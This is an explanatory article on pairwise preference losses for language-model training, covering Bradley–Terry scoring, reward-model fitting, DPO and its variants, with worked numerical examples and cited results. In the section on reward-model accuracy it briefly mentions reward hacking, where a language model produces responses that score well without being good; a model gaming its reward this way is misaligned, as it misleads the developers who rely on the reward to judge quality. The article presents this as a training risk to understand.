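# Pairwise preference losses: training on the gap between chosen and rejected responses

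## What a pairwise preference loss measures

A pairwise preference loss is a training objective for language models based on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. The loss falls as the better response's score increases relative to the worse one's. Developers use these losses late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions, to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or how cautious an answer should be.

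Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula behind most pairwise preference losses in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference for the modern use of comparisons in training. In that paper, people chose between clips of an agent playing Atari games, and the agent learned from their choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring network.

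### Probabilities, token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the special token that ends it. For example, if a response has three tokens, including the end token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

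The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, so practitioners work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. A log-probability is never above zero, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. Long responses have very low log-probabilities even when every token is unsurprising. For example, 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each give a total of about −45. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others.

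Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the log-probability in the most direct way possible. A developer gathers prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the loss in its standard form:

SFT loss = − average of log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. The loss on a single example is the negative log-probability, so the three-token response above has a loss of 2.30. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but on different data. Lambert explains that when training on example responses, they also leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

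SFT requires a person or another model to write the good response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such demonstrations are expensive, and that for politeness, harmlessness or creativity it is hard to name a single correct response. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers.

### Where the pairs come from and where they go

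Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A prompt with two responses and a label showing which one the rater preferred is called a preference pair. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

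The label for that pair doesn't record why the rater preferred the chosen response. The rater may have cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and the data would be the same in each case.

Methods of collecting preference data vary. Lambert describes interfaces where raters compare two responses on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and others with eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a better-or-worse label before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Another method is to rate each response separately and then pair the highest-rated one with a random lower-rated one. A program can sometimes label the pair, such as when only one of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct, or only one of two poems starts every sentence with the letter g, as the prompt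 required. Most of the popular datasets for direct training on pairs now use a strong model to judge other models' outputs.

In all of these methods, "chosen" means better than the other response in the pair. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

Developers then have two options. In the older one, they first train a reward model to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose training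 method ChatGPT largely followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

The second approach trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. DPO, the best-known method of this kind, is much simpler to run because it doesn't generate new responses during training.

In the older pipeline, the pairwise loss trains only the reward model. Gaikwad (2025) points out in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that the usual algorithms for the reinforcement learning step that follows weight each sampled response on its own, not in pairs. On the direct route, the pairwise loss acts on the language model's own probabilities.

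### From scores to a loss

To learn from a label like "the rater preferred the second answer", a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Real judges are noisy, so the rule has to yield a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At z = 0 it gives 0.5, at z = 1 it gives 0.731, and at z = 3 it gives 0.953. Negative inputs mirror the positive ones, so z = −1 gives 0.269.

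Bradley and Terry started from positive "strengths". If A has strength p and B has strength q, their model puts the chance that A wins at p / (p + q). Now write each strength as e raised to a score s, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s(A). The result is

P(judge prefers A to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

The formula depends only on the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different scale.

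The formula makes the fairly strong assumption that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison judges make. Margins between responses must therefore add up. In Gaikwad's illustration, if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 3, A must lead C by 5, which under Bradley–Terry means that judges prefer A to C more than 99% of the time. No set of scores can fit a group of raters whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right, but many methods inherit it untested.

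Given the formula, the loss follows from ordinary maximum likelihood: pick the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair this means minimizing

loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss depends only on the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2, the margin is 1, the preference probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Scores of −7 and −8 give the same probability and loss, because their margin is also −7 − (−8) = 1.

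Different changes in the scores can also reduce the loss by the same amount. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2, training could raise the chosen score to 4 or lower the rejected score to 1. It could also lower the chosen score to 2 and the rejected score to 0. Each of these changes increases the margin to 2 and reduces the loss to 0.127.

None of this depends on the logistic curve in particular. Gaikwad writes the general form as the average, over preference pairs, of

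ℓ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

where s is any way of scoring a response and ℓ is a function that falls as the margin grows, at least at first. The score can be the output of a reward model. It can also be a log-probability, and then the thing under training is the language model itself. (DPO measures the log-probability against the reference model's, but the reference model is frozen, so its contribution to each pair is a constant.)

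Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show why one family of functions serves both kinds of score. Each amounts to a classification problem, in which the system has to guess which of two responses the judge preferred, and statisticians have a long list of losses for that. Three of them underlie well-known preference methods: the logistic loss is the one in DPO, and the other two, the hinge and the squared loss, appear in methods called SLiC and IPO. In their plainest form they give these values:

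| Margin | Logistic: log(1 + e^(−margin)) | Hinge: max(0, 1 − margin) | Squared: (margin − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 4 |

The losses differ in whether they keep rewarding a wider margin. The hinge loss goes flat at a margin of 1. The squared loss reaches its minimum there and then rises, so not every loss in the family is a decreasing function of the margin. Tang and colleagues require only that the loss be decreasing at a margin of zero, which is enough to push the margin in the right direction. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so if the model can separate the training pairs perfectly, the loss keeps pushing the margin wider without limit.

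These differences affect how strongly training pushes on a given pair, and a developer will notice them when choosing settings. But every function in the family depends only on the gap between the two scores. Each returns the same value for scores of 3 and 2 as for −7 and −8, because the gap is 1 in both cases. Many of the published variants are even more alike. Gaikwad checked 33 preference methods with an algebraic procedure and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to the same form.

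### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the target in SFT is a curated answer, and the target in preference optimization is the ranking of candidate behaviors. For example, suppose one model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −7 and the rejected one −8, and a second model gives them −70 and −71. A loss on the difference between these log-probabilities is 0.313 for both models, but the SFT loss on the chosen response is 7 for the first model and 70 for the second.

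The first model would write exactly this response about once in 1,100 attempts, and the second about once in 10^30. An SFT loss reflects this difference because it scores the chosen response alone, against a fixed standard, and gets worse whenever that response's probability drops. But it doesn't include a rejected response, so it provides no direct information about what to avoid. A pairwise loss provides that information by scoring the chosen response relative to the rejected one instead of against a fixed standard.

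How much the overall level of the scores matters depends on what they represent. In a reward model, the level is largely a convention, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the rankings unchanged. In a language model, the level determines how likely the model is to produce the response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues observe in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that minimizing a loss of this kind only requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to grow. *SLIME* (2026) points out that the loss can therefore improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

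Preference pairs specify which of two responses the model should favor, and some losses also specify by how much. The pairs don't determine whether the chosen response becomes more likely than it was before training, or which other responses gain probability if it doesn't. Those outcomes may depend on the model's starting point, on how a single network links the probabilities of similar responses, or on an extra term the developer deliberately adds to the loss.

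## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT is still a good template for fitting a reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs and so contributed to several updates. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting and took less compute, since the network had to score each response only once.

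The team took a language model after SFT, removed the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of openly released models, explains that starting from the chat model gives the reward model the same knowledge as the model it will score. With less knowledge, it might favor made-up facts.

Training then minimizes −log σ(margin) over the pairs. For one pair, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

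gradient = −σ(−margin) × (∇s(chosen) − ∇s(rejected))

where ∇s is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that score fastest. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.731 at a margin of −1, so misranked pairs drive most of the learning. Any parameter that moves both scores equally gets no gradient at all. If the last layer adds a constant to every output, for example, comparisons never change that constant.

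### Scores without a level

The same cancellation applies to far more than one constant. Take any reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and add any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The margin of the new reward model on a pair is

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected)
= r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x)
= r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

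Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every margin unchanged, because both responses answer the same prompt and c(x) cancels. The loss and the ranking of responses to each prompt also stay the same. For example, c(x) could be the length of the prompt or a random number for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

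Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and both responses are correct, but the chosen one is more polite. Another prompt asks for a safe dose of a medicine and both responses are dangerously wrong, though the chosen one is less so. Here are two reward models for these pairs:

| | Capital: chosen | Capital: rejected | Dose: chosen | Dose: rejected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
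| Reward model A | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.220 |
| Reward model B | −2 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0.220 |

Reward model B is reward model A with 5 subtracted from every score on the capital question and 4 added to every score on the dose question. The margins are 1 and 2 under both models, so the losses are also the same, at 0.313 and 0.127. Reward model A scores the answers to the capital question higher than the answers to the dose question, and reward model B does the reverse. More comparisons between answers to the same question could not show which model is right, however many were collected.

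The proof depends on both responses sharing a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require a shared prompt, and proposes comparing answers to different prompts. This would make reward levels comparable across prompts, but raters would have to compare very different responses, such as a good sonnet and a good answer about tax.

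### Where the level matters

A developer using best-of-n sampling might generate sixteen answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. c(x) doesn't affect which answer is kept, because it adds the same amount to all sixteen scores.

Reinforcement learning is nearly as safe. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the ideal outcome has a known form, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use in their derivations:

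new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/γ)

Here γ is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. In practice, training uses samples, so a large c(x) could add noise, but common algorithms reduce this by first subtracting an estimate of the prompt's average reward.

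Applying one reward threshold to every prompt assumes that a given score means the same thing for each of them. Meta, for example, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and during reinforcement learning it used the safety score in place of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested cutoffs for six public reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. They set each cutoff to keep 30% of the responses in one half of the data. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46 to 60% of a successor dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets draw on different sources.

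Some ways of combining reward models can also cause problems. Adding their scores is safe, because shifts that depend only on the prompt add up to another shift that depends only on the prompt. Taking the minimum, a cautious way to combine models that disagree, isn't safe. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. The minimums are 0 and 1, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the minimums become 2 and 1, so A wins. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that medians and minimums are meaningless unless something fixes the level of each model's scores.

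The plain sum has a different weakness, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with two responses and two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both properties, while the other beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed Bradley–Terry scores, measured from the reference, are both 4.39, so training does not favor the response that does well on both.

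When both responses in a pair are bad, the pairwise loss doesn't mark either one as unacceptable. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs. Meta had also collected safety labels, and added a loss term that trained the reward model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of unsafe responses that the reward model detected rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at ranking pairs rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%.

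In practice, though, the levels that networks learn carry information about response quality. *Llama 2* reports that average reward scores tracked human ratings on a seven-point scale, despite the pairwise training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled HelpSteer responses from many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The responses they kept had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though the subtraction leaves every within-prompt ranking intact.

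This is probably because one network scores every prompt. If it learns from some pairs to score rude wording lower, it will also give low scores to two rude answers to another prompt. But the pairwise loss doesn't enforce this consistency across prompts. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores and almost none of the variation in human ratings.

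### Ways to set the level

Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. This is easy to do and gives reinforcement learning a convenient starting point. But the constant is the same for every prompt, so reward models A and B could both meet this condition and still score responses to the two questions differently.

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians over several reward models, so they needed a level for each prompt. They added a small penalty to the training objective:

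η × (s(chosen) + s(rejected))²

Their paper prints this term with a plus sign beside a log-likelihood to be maximized, which would reward large sums. To act as a penalty, it must be subtracted there or added to the loss. Shifting both scores of a pair by the same amount doesn't change its margin, so the penalty can pull their sum to zero without making the pairwise loss worse. Reward models A and B would both give scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on the capital question, and 1 and −1 on the dose question. The two models now agree, which is enough for taking a median. But the less dangerous dose now scores higher than the polite correct answer, because the penalty centers every pair on zero, whether its responses are good or bad.

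Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and then apply log σ. The subtraction removes c(x), and the log σ makes further gains count for little once a response clearly beats the reference. In their example with two properties, this multiplies the odds of the response that did well on both, relative to the other response, by about 1.8. A developer has to pick the reference with care, because "good" now means better than that reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness, an estimate of the 85th percentile of the model's own response scores.

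Margin terms address the strength of a preference. Meta's raters marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and the developers put this into the loss:

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)

In the larger of the two versions Meta tried, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0 for the four grades. At a score gap of 1, a "significantly better" pair gets a push of 0.881 instead of 0.269, so training keeps widening the gap. Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. The scores also drifted toward the extremes, which Meta noted could disturb reinforcement learning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports better results from scaling each pair's loss by the strength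 of the preference. Neither method recovers the level of the scores, because c(x) still cancels from the gap.

Absolute ratings, where people rate each response on its own, do restore it. If a reward model is trained to predict these ratings, adding c(x) to correct predictions increases the error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect by splitting that error into one part for differences between responses to the same prompt and another for the prompt's average. They trained otherwise identical reward models with correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and with no averages. In the larger of two model sizes, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the version with none. However, the version without averages ranked pairs slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%).

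The case against ratings is that people find comparisons easier, and that a rater may give the same response a 3 one day and a 4 another. But ratings and comparisons may work best together. On RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 93.0 for training on ratings, 92.7 for training with the scaled pairwise loss, and 93.7 for training on ratings first and then on pairs.

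### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption

A developer can test the consequences of the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Under the assumption, margins add, so odds multiply, and the odds of A against C must be 3.5. Judges must therefore prefer A to C 3.5/4.5 = 77.8% of the time.

Real judges may not produce 0.778, even if each of them follows the formula. Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters. The first prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and has no preference between B and C, so it prefers A to C with probability 0.9. The second prefers A to B with probability 0.3 and B to C with probability 0.9, which gives 0.794 for A over C. Averaging the two groups gives exactly 0.6 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C, but 0.847 for A over C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers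 of labels on the three pairs would predict about 0.63, 0.73 and 0.82, matching none of these averages. It would still rank the three responses correctly, which may be why the approximation often works.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a much weaker condition. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 0.7. Any model that gives each item a fixed score and adds the same kind of independent noise to each must satisfy this, whatever the shape of the noise. They had seven language models repeatedly compare pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. The language models violated the condition more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Violations remained when they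 held the wording and order of the options fixed, and some were cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

These choices were between short items rather than long responses. Language models also label much of the preference data now in use, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found similar inconsistencies when GPT-4-Turbo compared models' answers, especially when the models were of similar quality.

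Chawla and colleagues suggest that the choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, as with the two groups of raters above. Their fit to human answers to the moral dilemmas used the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. For some language models it returned only one, though they had also failed the test, so a mixture can't explain every failure.

### Pairwise accuracy and usefulness in training

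Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on comparisons from the labelers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% on comparisons from other labelers. These scores are close to the ceiling, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Llama 2* expresses the common hope that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model.

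Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, but reinforcement learning also depends on its size. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every response that the language model is likely to write, it provides little training signal, even if it ranks the responses perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled for the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

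They then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. They used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They built one reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

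The negative figure should be read with caution because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to separate accuracy from variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a less accurate reward model leaves more room for reward hacking, where the language model produces responses that score well without being good. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

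Other evidence suggests that accuracy is a weak guide once a reward model is reasonably good. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores roughly indicated training results for poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgments and had similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one language model kept improving on tests of science, coding and following instructions, while the other's results collapsed.

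In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to accuracy counting every ranking error equally. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the language model's current average. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a better one but scores the bad one below that average, the error does little harm. It can even help if the better response was mediocre and training would otherwise have stalled on it.

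Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore ignores errors in which all the rejected responses score below the average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. It usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The best reward model may also depend on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with different language models, and which one performed best varied with the language model. A trial run on the intended language model is a more direct test than any benchmark, but it has to last long enough to reveal a collapse like the one in *R-Align*.

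## Training a language model directly on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by starting from the objective of the older pipeline and rearranging it until the separate reward model dropped out.

### From the reward objective to a loss on pairs

For one prompt x, the objective is a high average reward without a large move away from the reference model:

maximize the average, over responses y that π writes, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

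Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model, and beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces.

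To find the best π for a given reward, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Only the KL term depends on π. It can't be negative, and it is zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. (Policy is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses what to do or write.)

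Taking logarithms of the definition and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is now a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the margin, just as c(x) did for reward models. Putting that margin into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

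The quantity β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that π can be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them.

The method is practical because Z(x) cancels. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 responses of 200 tokens. Without Z(x), the loss needs only four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model.

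But the cancellation also removes the absolute level of the scores, which matters more here than for a reward model because the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. With beta at 0.1, lowering both implicit rewards by 0.1 divides both responses' probabilities by 2.7 and leaves the loss unchanged.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

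This gradient has the same form as the reward model's, with log-probabilities as the scores and an extra factor of beta. The weight σ(−margin) is again large on misranked pairs and near zero on pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair because training begins from the reference model, where all margins are zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

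Beta determines how far the probabilities must move to produce a wide margin. At a beta of 0.1, the weight drops to 0.047 only when the margin reaches 3, which requires the ratio of chosen to rejected probability to grow by a factor of e^30, or about 10^13. This is less extreme than it sounds for long responses, since a change of 0.1 in log probability per token adds up to 30 over 300 tokens.

Ranking a pair correctly, in this sense, means favoring the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference model did. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.10. The margin is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, which is positive, but the model is still five times as likely to write the rejected response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO only about half of the training pairs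 had a higher average log-probability per token for the chosen response.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Each half of the gradient has its intended effect when applied alone, but both halves change the same parameters, so a combined step can lower both probabilities.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses and beta is 0.1. The data contain one pair, in which A is chosen and B is rejected.

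| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C | D | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Policy one | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.585 |
| Policy two | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.90 | 0.585 |

The margins are

policy one: 0.1 × (log(0.50/0.30) − log(0.05/0.30)) = 0.1 × (0.511 + 1.792) = 0.230

policy two: 0.1 × (log(0.02/0.30) − log(0.002/0.30)) = 0.1 × (−2.708 + 5.011) = 0.230

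and both give a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.230)) = 0.585. Each policy makes A ten times as likely as B, and the loss depends on nothing else.

Policy one writes the preferred answer, A, 50% of the time. Policy two writes A 2% of the time and D 90% of the time. No judge has compared D with any other answer, so D could be better than A, or it could be gibberish. The SFT loss on A is 0.693 for policy one and 3.912 for policy two, so it easily distinguishes the two policies.

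The KL divergence would also separate them. It is 0.22 for policy one and 1.22 for policy two, so the objective behind DPO penalizes policy two more than five times as heavily. Tang and colleagues explain where that penalty went. Near a margin of zero, the DPO loss is roughly

0.693 − margin/2 + margin²/8

The squared term keeps the model near its starting point only on the responses in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL divergence involves a similar squared log-ratio, but averaged over the responses the model itself writes. For policy two, 90% of those are D, which the dataset doesn't contain. In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the two penalties moved together when beta was large and the model stayed near its starting point, but not when beta was small.

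The loss doesn't favor policy two either. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, gradient descent would raise A's parameter, lower B's by the same amount and leave the other two unchanged. At a loss of 0.585, the probabilities would be about 0.66, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.14. Real networks share parameters among all responses, so they can end up much closer to policy two.

### Other functions of the margin

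Several well-known alternatives to DPO change the function or the score but still train on a gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO, which aims for a fixed gap:

IPO loss = (log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ serves the same purpose as beta. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. A fixed target stops the gap from widening endlessly, which the logistic loss encourages, but it doesn't determine how probable either response is. Policies one and two both have a gap of log 10 = 2.303, so both have an IPO loss of 7.28.

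Reaching the target doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the chosen response, either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for pairs where the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. At τ = 0.1, the proof applies when the rejected response is more than e^5 (about 148) times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model. If the ratio starts at e^6, an IPO loss of zero still leaves the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely.

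SLiC, in the version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human preferences, uses a hinge on the plain log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds an SFT term:

SLiC loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(target)

With δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments, the hinge is already zero for both policies. The SFT term distinguishes them if the target is A. For the target, Zhao and colleagues used either an ordinary SFT example or the best of several sampled responses. They tested the loss on summaries of Reddit posts, using a ranking model to compare them with human-written summaries. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone raised the win rate from 45% to 52%, while SLiC on the same human comparisons reached 83%. Part of that gain may come from length, since the average summary grew from 24 words to 41.

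SimPO also drops the reference model, and scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β × log π(chosen)/length(chosen) − β × log π(rejected)/length(rejected) − γ )

Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. The constant γ sets a target margin, as in IPO, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past that target. They recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 on this per-token scale and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, a Mistral 7B model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% when trained with SimPO and 15.1% when trained with DPO.

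Averaging over tokens changes how a fall in both probabilities affects the loss. If A and B have the same length, policies one and two again have equal losses. If A has 20 tokens and B has 10, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss is 0.956 for policy one and 0.770 for policy two. Policy two has the lower loss because the same drop in total log-probability is smaller per token for the longer response. If B is the longer response, policy one has the lower loss.

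The choice of loss function may matter less than the tuning of beta. Tang and colleagues compared logistic, hinge, squared and other losses in a controlled summarization setting and found that all of them reached similar peak performance, but at different values of beta. The squared loss did best with beta near 1, and most of the others did best with beta near 10.

### What finite data leaves open

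A policy over four responses has three free quantities, because the probabilities must add up to one. The pair A and B constrains one of them, the ratio of their probabilities, and the other two can take any values. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a three-response example that has infinitely many minimizers for this reason.

The labels cause a separate problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic. If judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of A to B by 9^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If judges always prefer A, the reward gap is infinite, and the ideal policy gives B zero probability whatever the value of β.

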